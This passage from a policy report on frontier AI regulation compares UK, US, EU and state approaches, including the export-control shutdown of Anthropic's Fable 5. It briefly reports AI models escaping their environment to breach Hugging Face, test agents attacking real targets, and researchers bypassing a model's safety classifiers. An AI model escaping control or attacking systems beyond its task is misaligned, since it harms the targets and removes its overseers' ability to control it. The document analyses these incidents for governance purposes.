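Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models. Late that year Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a law would follow in 2025. Tech Monitor reported that the law would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, independent of his department. The government also told the Commons science committee that it would soon consult on binding rules. But the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science,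 Innovation and Technology Committee report* shows that ministers wanted a statutory footing to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, which would not necessarily give it the power to compel anyone.

The consultation did not appear. A witness told a parliamentary inquiry of rumours that it had slipped into the new year (evidence published by UK Parliament). The witness expected it to be very narrow, since the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". In July 2025 an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, and the minister replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Peers received much the same reply that October (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*), as did an MP who raised independent safety assessments (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

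Successive UK governments have preferred to have existing regulators deal with each use of AI, a policy that *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces back to before ChatGPT. The policy works tolerably for a hospital's diagnostic tool, which a medical regulator can inspect, but badly for a general-purpose model that might help someone build a biological weapon, because that danger belongs to no sector and exists before any business has put the model to use. Ritchie adds in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the institute does not solve this problem, since it could identify a serious risk and still have no power to respond.

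The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's bills for the session, contained no AI bill. In July a minister told the Lords that the government was preparing a "regulation for growth" bill and would otherwise "legislate where we need to", according to Hansard.

Parliament became more insistent after that summer's incidents. On 4 September, the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the AI minister to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, counted 20 recommendations, to which ministers had two months to reply.

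The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the most detailed plan in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It lists ten gaps in British safeguards, beginning with the lack of any definition of unacceptable harm or any risk threshold.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham partly addressed this on 30 November, when he told MPs that AI was near a "tipping point". He wants developers to disclose risks, report incidents and let independent experts assess them, and he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). He offered companies the institute's help with evaluation but announced no power to require it. He is seeking these safeguards through an international agreement,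 the proposed Manchester Compact, and Business Quarter reported in December that he had indicated this should come before a British bill. The business committee had warned against that sequence. The summit meant to agree the compact is in November 2027, so a bill that followed it could hardly become law before 2028.

### The powers a statute would need

To set and enforce thresholds, a public body would need the powers and protections in the table. Each is similar to one that other British regulators already have.

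| Power or protection | Problem it solves | Existing British example |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of large training runs | The regulator may not know that a model is coming | Laboratories must notify the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) before they first carry out genetic modification |
| Access before release | A developer can refuse or restrict a test | The medicines regulator examines trial evidence before a drug goes on sale; Ofcom, the communications regulator, can make online services run tests |
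| Binding limits | Companies write and revise their own thresholds | The Prudential Regulation Authority sets how much capital banks must hold |
| Orders to pause or withdraw | A developer can ignore advice | HSE inspectors can stop dangerous work; the Office for Nuclear Regulation can order a shutdown |
| Penalties | Disobeying an order might be profitable | Ofcom can fine online services £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
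| Protection of secrets | A leak could expose a model's weights or weaknesses | Staff of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) commit a crime if they disclose firms' confidential information without authority |
| Appeal | The regulator may be wrong | Firms can take FCA decisions to the Upper Tribunal, which can hear new evidence |
| Independent funding | Ministers who want AI investment could starve the regulator | The FCA charges the firms it regulates |

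Most large training runs take place abroad, where a British duty to notify would be hard to enforce directly. Parliament could instead impose the duty on anyone who intends to offer the resulting model in Britain. Direct enforcement would be easier against Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

Britain could avoid the EU's dispute over unreleased models by imposing duties on training and internal use from the start. The business committee wants its regulator to be able to pause high-risk training and testing, and to delay or ban deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. A material change in a model's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

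The committee thinks ministers, who are accountable to Parliament, should decide what risks society accepts, using technical evidence from the institute. The regulator would enforce the resulting binding limits. This division of roles fits the method for deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold. Ministers could set the tolerated probability of a mass-casualty attack in regulations, and the regulator could turn it into capability limits and test scores, then update the tests without going back to Parliament. Banking rules also offer a model for the safety margin, since banks hold capital partly because their estimates of risk may be wrong.

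For emergency orders, the Health and Safety Executive's prohibition notice is a better model than the EU's interim measures, which depend on an apparent infringement. An inspector can issue a notice if they think an activity risks serious personal injury, even if nobody has broken a rule. The notice can take effect immediately, and an appeal does not suspend it unless the tribunal says so. With a similar power, a British regulator could have ordered a company to stop a test whose agents had reached real targets, and decided later whether the company was at fault. Such a broad power over a whole industry would need a fast appeal and probably an expiry date for each order, for example 28 days unless a tribunal renews it.

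A maximum fine of 10% would be more than three times the EU's. A developer in a close race might still pay it to launch on time, so the power to stop a release matters more.

Independence would be expensive. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated in 2024 that established safety regulators typically cost over £100 million a year to run, and thought regulating AI might cost more because of the skills and computing involved. The AI Security Institute's £66 million pays for research and testing, not inspectors or litigation. A levy on developers could cover the difference. A handful of companies would provide most of the money, so Parliament should make payment compulsory and not let the regulator negotiate the amount with them.

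The business committee would also make it mandatory to report incidents and near misses, and would protect whistleblowers. Without these measures, a British regulator with all the powers in the table would still have learned of the Hugging Face breach from public statements.

### The Ada Lovelace and ControlAI proposals

The two best-known British proposals would use such powers at different stages. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, focuses on release. It argued in 2024 that testing means little unless somebody can refuse approval, as medicines regulators can. It wanted the AI Security Institute and sector regulators to be able to demand models, training data and documentation, block a release, and remove unsafe products from sale. Companies would have to comply to operate in the UK, a market of nearly 70 million people.

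It was also sceptical of testing models in isolation. A developer may change a model after the test, so the public uses a version that officials haven't examined. Testing a model also reveals little about the safety of a medical or legal product built on it. For that reason, it wanted the AI Security Institute to develop product tests with sector regulators, a much wider job than looking for catastrophic risks.

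By July 2026 the think tank had changed its position, or at least its emphasis, on who should hold the powers. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises a new report in which the think tank calls for a dedicated regulator that can compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when harm appears. The think tank praises the AI Security Institute's technical ability but finds it disconnected from regulatory action.

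ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, proposes intervening much earlier. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would make the AI Security Institute the regulator and have it issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need a training licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP, and would have to present plans for reducing the risks and shutting the model down. Cloud companies and data centres would need a compute licence once their capacity passed 10^17 FLOP per second, and would have to check who their customers were. Anyone building on a licensed model would need an application licence, which would be granted automatically if the product did not significantly increase the model's abilities.

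The compute licence would cover more organisations than its purpose requires. Its limit of 10^17 FLOP per second is equivalent to about 100 of the chips that trained Llama 3.1, each of which can perform about 10^15. Running at 40% of peak speed, 100 chips would take nearly eight years to perform 10^25 FLOP. Many universities and ordinary businesses would need a licence although they could never train a model that required one. A limit of 10^19, or about 10,000 chips, would cover data centres that could perform that much computation in a month. The lower limit makes sense only if the regulator also wants to watch for people running powerful models trained by others.

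ControlAI would also ban certain capabilities in models of any size, and proposes these bans as the unacceptable-risk thresholds that governments promised at Seoul. It would prohibit AI systems from surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, escaping their designated environments, or improving other AI systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal sets no such limits, but a tester could not apply ControlAI's as written. ControlAI does not say how to measure intelligence in "general tasks". Read literally, the ban on AI improving other AI systems would apply to a programmer who asked a chatbot to correct training code. The rule against escape is clearer, and would have covered the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, though only after they had escaped.

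A later ControlAI draft defines superintelligence by what it could do to the state. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, introduced the draft as a private member's bill in September 2026. The bill would prohibit systems that could seriously damage national security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, as quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

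The Ada Lovelace Institute's approach is easier to enact than ControlAI's, because Parliament could pass the powers now and set the limits when the evidence is better. But requiring approval at release does nothing about a dangerous model that a company uses only internally. ControlAI is right to start before training, and a duty to give notice of large training runs would achieve part of this without licensing every data centre.

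### Separating the tester from the regulator

There is a serious case for leaving the institute as it is. The minister told the Lords in June that developers give it early access because they respect it. De Zoete likewise attributes its access to "trusted relationships". A company that now lets the institute's staff read a model's chain of thought might send lawyers to the next meeting if those staff could order a recall. It would still have to hand over whatever the law specified, but officials can only demand what they know to ask for. Informal warnings, such as an engineer's remark that a model has started behaving oddly, would be among the first things lost.

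This argument became weaker in September 2026, when trust did not get the institute access to Mythos 5.1. Developers also do not reject compulsion in principle. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports that OpenAI wants governments to impose mandatory safety requirements on frontier companies, including independent assessments. The article adds that this is partly self-interested, because a rich company can afford expensive tests more easily than its smaller rivals can. A company that favours regulation in general may still fight a specific order against it.

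The other objection is harder to answer while one body does both testing and enforcement, because the institute would be judging its own tests. If it had been the regulator in July 2026, when its test agents attacked real targets, it would have had to divide the blame between Anthropic and its own test design. In any appeal against a withdrawal order, the company would challenge the test, and the institute would have to defend it with its reputation at stake.

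The business committee avoids this by keeping the regulator separate from the institute. Britain already does something similar for cybersecurity, where the National Cyber Security Centre gives technical advice and other bodies enforce the rules. Under such an arrangement, the regulator would order a test, and the institute would run it under a published protocol and send the results to the regulator and the company. The regulator would then hear the company's objections, ask another laboratory to repeat any disputed test, and decide whether the model was over the limit.

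Keeping the regulator separate from the institute would also preserve some of the companies' candour, if the law limited what the institute could pass on. The regulator would receive the results of any test it had ordered, but the institute would not share what a company told it during voluntary research unless that revealed an imminent danger of serious harm. Parliament would have to draft that exception narrowly, or companies would treat every conversation with the institute as a conversation with the regulator. Any binding limit would still make companies somewhat less open, whoever enforced it, because they would know that a bad result could block a launch.

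The arrangement has drawbacks. The regulator would need its own specialists to question the institute's findings, and both bodies would be recruiting from the same small group of people. Passing results between them also takes time, so the regulator should be able to issue a short-term emergency order based on a preliminary result.

The institute would still need its own statute, though a much shorter one. Kyle's plan for an arm's-length body would make it harder for ministers to suppress an unwelcome finding, particularly about a company whose investment they were seeking. The law could also require the institute to answer to Parliament. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that it had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for confirmation.

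## United States: voluntary testing, export controls and proposed laws

In June 2026 the American government used an export control law to make a company withdraw two frontier models. Neither the European Commission nor the British government has forced such a withdrawal. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement for new AI models. No published threshold applied to the two models, and the American body that tests AI has no power to block a model.

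### CAISI and its agreements

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards agency. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a wider shift in federal policy from AI safety towards security threats such as cyberattacks.

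CAISI gets access to models by agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to provide their major new models before and after public release, and many of the other leading developers later did the same, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The 2024 agreements had no provision for publishing test results. CAISI cannot force a company to provide a model, and it cannot block a release. It has no more of these powers than the British institute, but it sits in the department that runs export controls.

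### A classified threshold

The White House's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a second voluntary system. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for up to 90 days, and that Trump withdrew that draft on 21 May over concerns about competition with Chinese models.

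The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at cyberattacks would fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service also warns that the system could miss dangers if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find them.

Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, points out that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question clearly matters to the British institute, which had no early access to Mythos 5.1. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download.

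### How the government stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

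On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied anywhere in the world and included Anthropic's own staff. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

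The government has not published any test that the models failed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese open model, Kimi K2.7.

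Anthropic had reason to play the problem down, but the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official gave Fox Business a different explanation, blaming Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. This explanation concerns the company's conduct, not a level of ability that the model had exceeded.

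It is hard to find a rule that fits what the government did. If the limit was the ability shown in the Amazon report, at least eight other models exceeded it and stayed available. If the limit was a powerful underlying model with safeguards that can be bypassed, it would probably rule out every model of that class, given the British institute's success in bypassing safeguards. After the shutdown, Anthropic proposed judging how serious a bypass is by scoring how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would probably have scored low on how much ability it unlocks.

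Lutnick soon eased the restrictions, letting a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 on 26 June. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the company had also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did find the old safeguards that strong, its findings do little to explain why the model had to be withdrawn.

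On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, after telling the government who they were. It did this at the government's request, without needing a letter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The administration approved a broad launch by 8 July.

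### The legal basis and the right of appeal

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

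The letter relied on two provisions, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the Commerce Department's regulations, covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

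Neither provision fits well. The second concerns named countries, but the letter applied to every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, since the user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never obtains the weights. The department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

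The government's best reply is that repeated access can transfer some of a model's abilities through distillation, in which someone sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the same regulations allow companies to show object code (the machine-readable form of a program) to foreign nationals in the United States, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

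Four members of the House, two from each party, also asked whether the department had skipped the consultation and public notice that the 2018 act requires. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asks what evidence the department had, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restrictions lifted.

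Anthropic had few ways to appeal. Export regulations generally let a company ask an under secretary in the Commerce Department to reconsider a decision, but the under secretary's superior had signed this order. The 2018 act also exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of whether an agency acted reasonably. A company can still argue in court that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, and an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada did so in a lawsuit filed on 23 June. The controls ended a week later, so the court may never rule on them.

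Trump's order would not have helped Anthropic in court either. Its disclaimer says only that "nothing in this section" authorises mandatory licensing, so it does not limit export powers. A later clause says the order creates no enforceable rights.

### A licensing system in practice

Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the government's steps together amount to de facto licensing, though no single step does. The government had shut down one company's models two weeks before its "request" to OpenAI, so the request carried an obvious threat. The centre leans left, but some on the right agree. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the writer recalls predicting an involuntary approval system when Trump signed the order. The libertarian Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails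 on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on superintelligence, has said the government would probably impose export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate".

This description seems right for companies whose models the government considers dangerous. From 12 to 30 June, Anthropic needed an actual licence. Since then, no developer appears to have refused a request, and none has much reason to. But the system lacks the main advantage of licensing, which is that an applicant can find out what it has to show.

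The episode showed that a government can stop a model within hours, at least when the model runs on the company's own servers. That speed is valuable if a model is helping attackers. Conner acknowledges that another administration might have acted similarly.

The missing standard is a problem even if the shutdown was justified. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5. A developer that doesn't know the limit cannot judge whether such an effort is enough, and may waste money or release a model that the government withdraws three days later. Without a standard, outsiders also cannot check whether the government treats rival developers alike, which matters here because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a contract dispute. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concludes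 that it is hard to tell whether the government acted for safety or to hurt a company it disliked.

Keeping some of the tests secret makes sense, because developers could train their models on published tasks and adversaries could learn what American agencies look for. The government could classify only the tasks and still publish the ability it is worried about, the score that counts as too high, the safety margin and the decision procedure. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes using any threshold, published or classified, only as a first screen, followed by tests of dangerous abilities and checks on how the developer plans to release the model.

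### The proposed federal laws

Congress could give the government a proper power to stop models and set conditions for using that power. The main bill before Congress is the Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes its main provisions. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill based on a "duty of care", according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own plan, which MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* summarises.

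On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill.

| Proposal | Who sets the limit | Who tests | What the government can order | What must be shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | The commerce secretary, case by case | Independent organisations licensed by a new under secretary | Suspension or restriction of development | "Imminent catastrophic risk" |
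| Senate draft | Nobody sets a fixed limit; companies must take "reasonable" steps | Developers supply proof, and government auditors can test | A block on release, which a company can challenge in federal court | Not settled |
| Cantwell plan | NIST, in risk-based standards | Government and independent experts, with independent audits | Audits before release | That the developer meets the federal safeguards |
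| Anthropic draft | A court, case by case | Evaluators who need no licence | A block on a model, through a court | The government must prove an imminent catastrophic risk |

The Fable 5 case shows how much these differences matter. On the public evidence, a technique that mostly turned up known flaws was not an imminent catastrophic risk, so Lutnick would have struggled to justify the shutdown under the Frontier Act. Anthropic's draft would also have required him to convince a judge. Under the Senate draft, Anthropic would have had to show that its precautions were reasonable, and could have cited thousands of hours of testing by governments and outside experts. Under Cantwell's plan, the argument would have taken place before the launch, when an auditor might have found the same weakness without disrupting customers.

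"Imminent" is a poor standard for enforcing a capability threshold, though Anthropic's wish for a judge is understandable after June. In the earlier worked example, a government tolerated an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year of a mass-casualty attack. A model that added 1 in 1,000 would be ten times over that limit, yet would most likely lead to no attack for centuries, so no court would call the danger imminent. A capability threshold is meant to require safeguards before a danger gets close. Congress could reserve the imminence test for emergency orders that take effect before a hearing. The government would then need to prove only that a model has crossed a published limit before demanding safeguards or delaying a release.

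Anthropic's draft also falls short of the law Amodei has asked for. Under the draft, the government could act only against imminent catastrophe, so it would rarely block a model for crossing a capability threshold.

A September bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create an AI Safety Board and impose daily penalties. Schatz wants Congress to act before something "horrifying" happens (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). Daily penalties suit an order to stop because the total grows until the company complies.

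None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, and senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a package. A law requiring approval before release could face a First Amendment challenge if courts treated models or their output as speech. Published criteria, quick decisions and a prompt hearing before a judge would help such a law survive and fix much of what was wrong with the June order.

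### California and New York

The states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Later amendments brought it close to California's law and set it to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same |
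| Developers with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | The same |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

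SB 53 counts a harm as catastrophic only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. SB 53's compute threshold is ten times the EU's, which would exclude DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that includes the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. The state therefore has a clear right to information about unreleased models, a right the Commission may not have. The duty to report incidents is narrower. Loss of control alone would not have obliged OpenAI to report the breach at Hugging Face, because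 the breach injured nobody.

Under both laws, officials can penalise a developer that publishes no framework, breaks its published framework or makes false statements about it, but they cannot reject the developer's own threshold as too high. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have come closer to giving them that power, because it prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that prohibition.

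This gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose company A commits in its framework to hold back any model that scores at least 50% on a hacking test, while company B sets its limit at 90%. If each releases a model that scores 60%, only A has broken the law, although the models are equally dangerous. A could have avoided the violation by raising its limit before the release, since SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a rival does are also lawful.

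The penalties are small for companies of this size. Anthropic was worth $965 billion after the funding round it completed before the June shutdown, so SB 53's maximum penalty is about a millionth of the company's value. Bad publicity and the risk of being caught in a false statement probably do more than the penalties to make developers follow their frameworks.

Even these modest laws may not last. In December 2025 Trump ordered agencies to withhold some federal funds from states that regulate AI, and a group of Democratic senators introduced a bill to cancel that order (Maui Now, *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium*, 2026). The Senate draft and Anthropic's bill would both override some state laws, though Anthropic has said it will rewrite that part. In a September letter to senators, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups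 asked for binding federal standards that states could still exceed. If Congress overrode the state laws without defining "reasonable", American developers could lose their clearest legal duty to publish thresholds and have no common limit in its place.

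## Whether external thresholds can change what companies do

A company that wants to release a dangerous model will weigh the gain against the penalty a regulator might impose. The earlier two-company game shows how large the expected penalty must be to deter release. Without a regulator, both companies release. Suppose each now expects to lose *k* points by releasing, where *k* is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it.

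| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 − *k* |
| **A releases** | A gets 5 − *k*, B gets 0 | A gets 1 − *k*, B gets 1 − *k* |

If B holds, A gets 3 by holding and 5 − *k* by releasing, so holding is better for A when *k* exceeds 2. If B releases, A gets 0 by holding and 1 − *k* by releasing, so holding is better when *k* exceeds 1. A penalty above 2 therefore makes holding the better choice for each company, whatever the other does. Both then hold and get 3, and neither incurs the penalty.

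With a penalty between 1 and 2, each company wants to do the opposite of what it expects the other to do, so one will probably release its model and the other will hold its model back. If attackers need only one dangerous model, the public gains little.

If B is outside the regulator's reach, it faces no penalty and releases its model regardless of what A does. A holds its model back if *k* exceeds 1. The regulator needs a smaller penalty to restrain A, but the danger remains because B's model is still available. Compared with having no regulator, A drops from 1 point to 0 and B rises from 1 to 5.

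A threshold's effect on companies therefore depends on the size of the penalty, the chance of paying it and the share of developers the threshold covers. The EU has problems with all three, but coverage is the most serious.

### What a fine is worth

Under the AI Act, a hypothetical company with a turnover of €10 billion would face a maximum fine of 3% of turnover, or €300 million. If it sees a 20% chance of paying the maximum, the expected cost is €60 million.

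Suppose the company's new model would earn €80 million a month in profit, a quarter of it in the EU. Releasing the model three months before the safeguards are ready would bring in an extra €240 million, four times the expected fine. The expected fine would deter the company only if the head start were shorter than about three weeks. To deter a three-month head start, the chance of paying the maximum fine would have to be over 80%. If the €240 million corresponds to the 2 points that a company gains in the game by releasing alone, the expected fine corresponds to a *k* of only 0.5.

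The power to keep a model off the market is a stronger threat than a fine. If the Commission blocked the new model for a year, the company would lose €240 million in EU profit, which would cancel the whole gain from launching early. But the company can avoid both the fine and the block by launching early everywhere except the EU.

| What the company does | Profit from the head start (€ million) | Expected cost of EU action (€ million) | Gain over waiting (€ million) |
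|---|---|---|---|
| Waits everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Releases everywhere, risking only a fine | 240 | 60 | 180 |
| Releases everywhere, and the EU is certain to block the model for a year | 240 | 300 | −60 |
| Releases early outside the EU only | 180 | 0 | 180 |

The last row shows the EU's basic problem. By controlling access to a market that supplies a quarter of a company's profit, the EU can remove only a quarter of the company's reward for rushing. To remove more, it would need some power over what the company does elsewhere.

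A company with large income from other products risks a much larger maximum fine than a specialist AI company does for the same offence. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion, which could easily exceed what one model earns.

Google's experience suggests that even a small fine can help change what a company does. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. That was less than 0.3% of the turnover Christoph's figure implies. In September Google changed its search results so that they no longer favoured its other services, according to etailment. Google probably cared more about avoiding further action than about the money. However, it could not have escaped by holding a product back from Europe for a few months, because the case concerned a service it was already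 selling there.

### Whether the AI Office could prove a breach

The 20% in the example is an assumption, and the real figure depends heavily on how many capable people the regulator employs. The unit that would evaluate models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A Commission official told Soares that the AI safety team had 38 of the Office's 145 staff. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Virkkunen told the European Parliament the safety unit had over 40. These counts probably describe the same unit.

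All of these figures are well below what outside experts have recommended. The table compares the official's figures with the advice of the Code's chairs and the Swiss think tank Pour Demain. The chairs' advice comes from a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, and Pour Demain's is as Christoph reports it.

| Group | Staff |
|---|---|
| AI safety team, July 2026 | 38 |
| Regulation and compliance team, July 2026 | 34 |
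| Extra posts proposed for the whole AI Office | 38 |
| Chairs' advice for the AI safety unit | 100 |
| Chairs' advice for everyone implementing the Act | 200 |
| Pour Demain's advice for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 | At least 160 |

If all the extra posts went to the two teams, they would have 110 people between them. The posts still depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

The Code's chairs expected the rules to cover at most 15 providers. If each released four models a year and ten people spent two weeks testing each model, the tests would take 1,200 working weeks, or roughly 26 people's time for a year. That would leave ten of the 36 people to read every safety framework, follow up incidents and prepare cases that can hold up in court. The Office can hire outside experts and concentrate on the most capable models, but it could not examine every release in depth.

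Hiring is also a cheap way to increase *k*. At an assumed €150,000 each, the 38 extra posts would cost less than €6 million a year. If the extra staff raised the company's chance of paying a fine from 20% to 40%, the expected fine would double to €120 million. Doubling the maximum fine would have the same effect but would require a change in the law.

Recruiting staff may be harder than finding the money. The chairs wanted the Commission to copy the British institute, which used head-hunters, quick hiring and salaries that were unusually high for government to attract people from the leading AI companies. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that at least two people left the Office for the British institute in 2025. It also compared the institute's initial £100 million in funding with the Office's €46.5 million.

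Britain's lead in testing resources may widen. Its institute already has more than 100 technical staff, and in October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The American institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But the British institute has no power to stop a release, and the EU, which does, has perhaps a third as many technical staff to use that power.

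### Models that companies withheld from Europe

Companies have sometimes launched AI models later in Europe than in the United States, or not launched them in Europe at all. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers 375 models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these models in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, delaying or withholding about 26% of its models in the EU.

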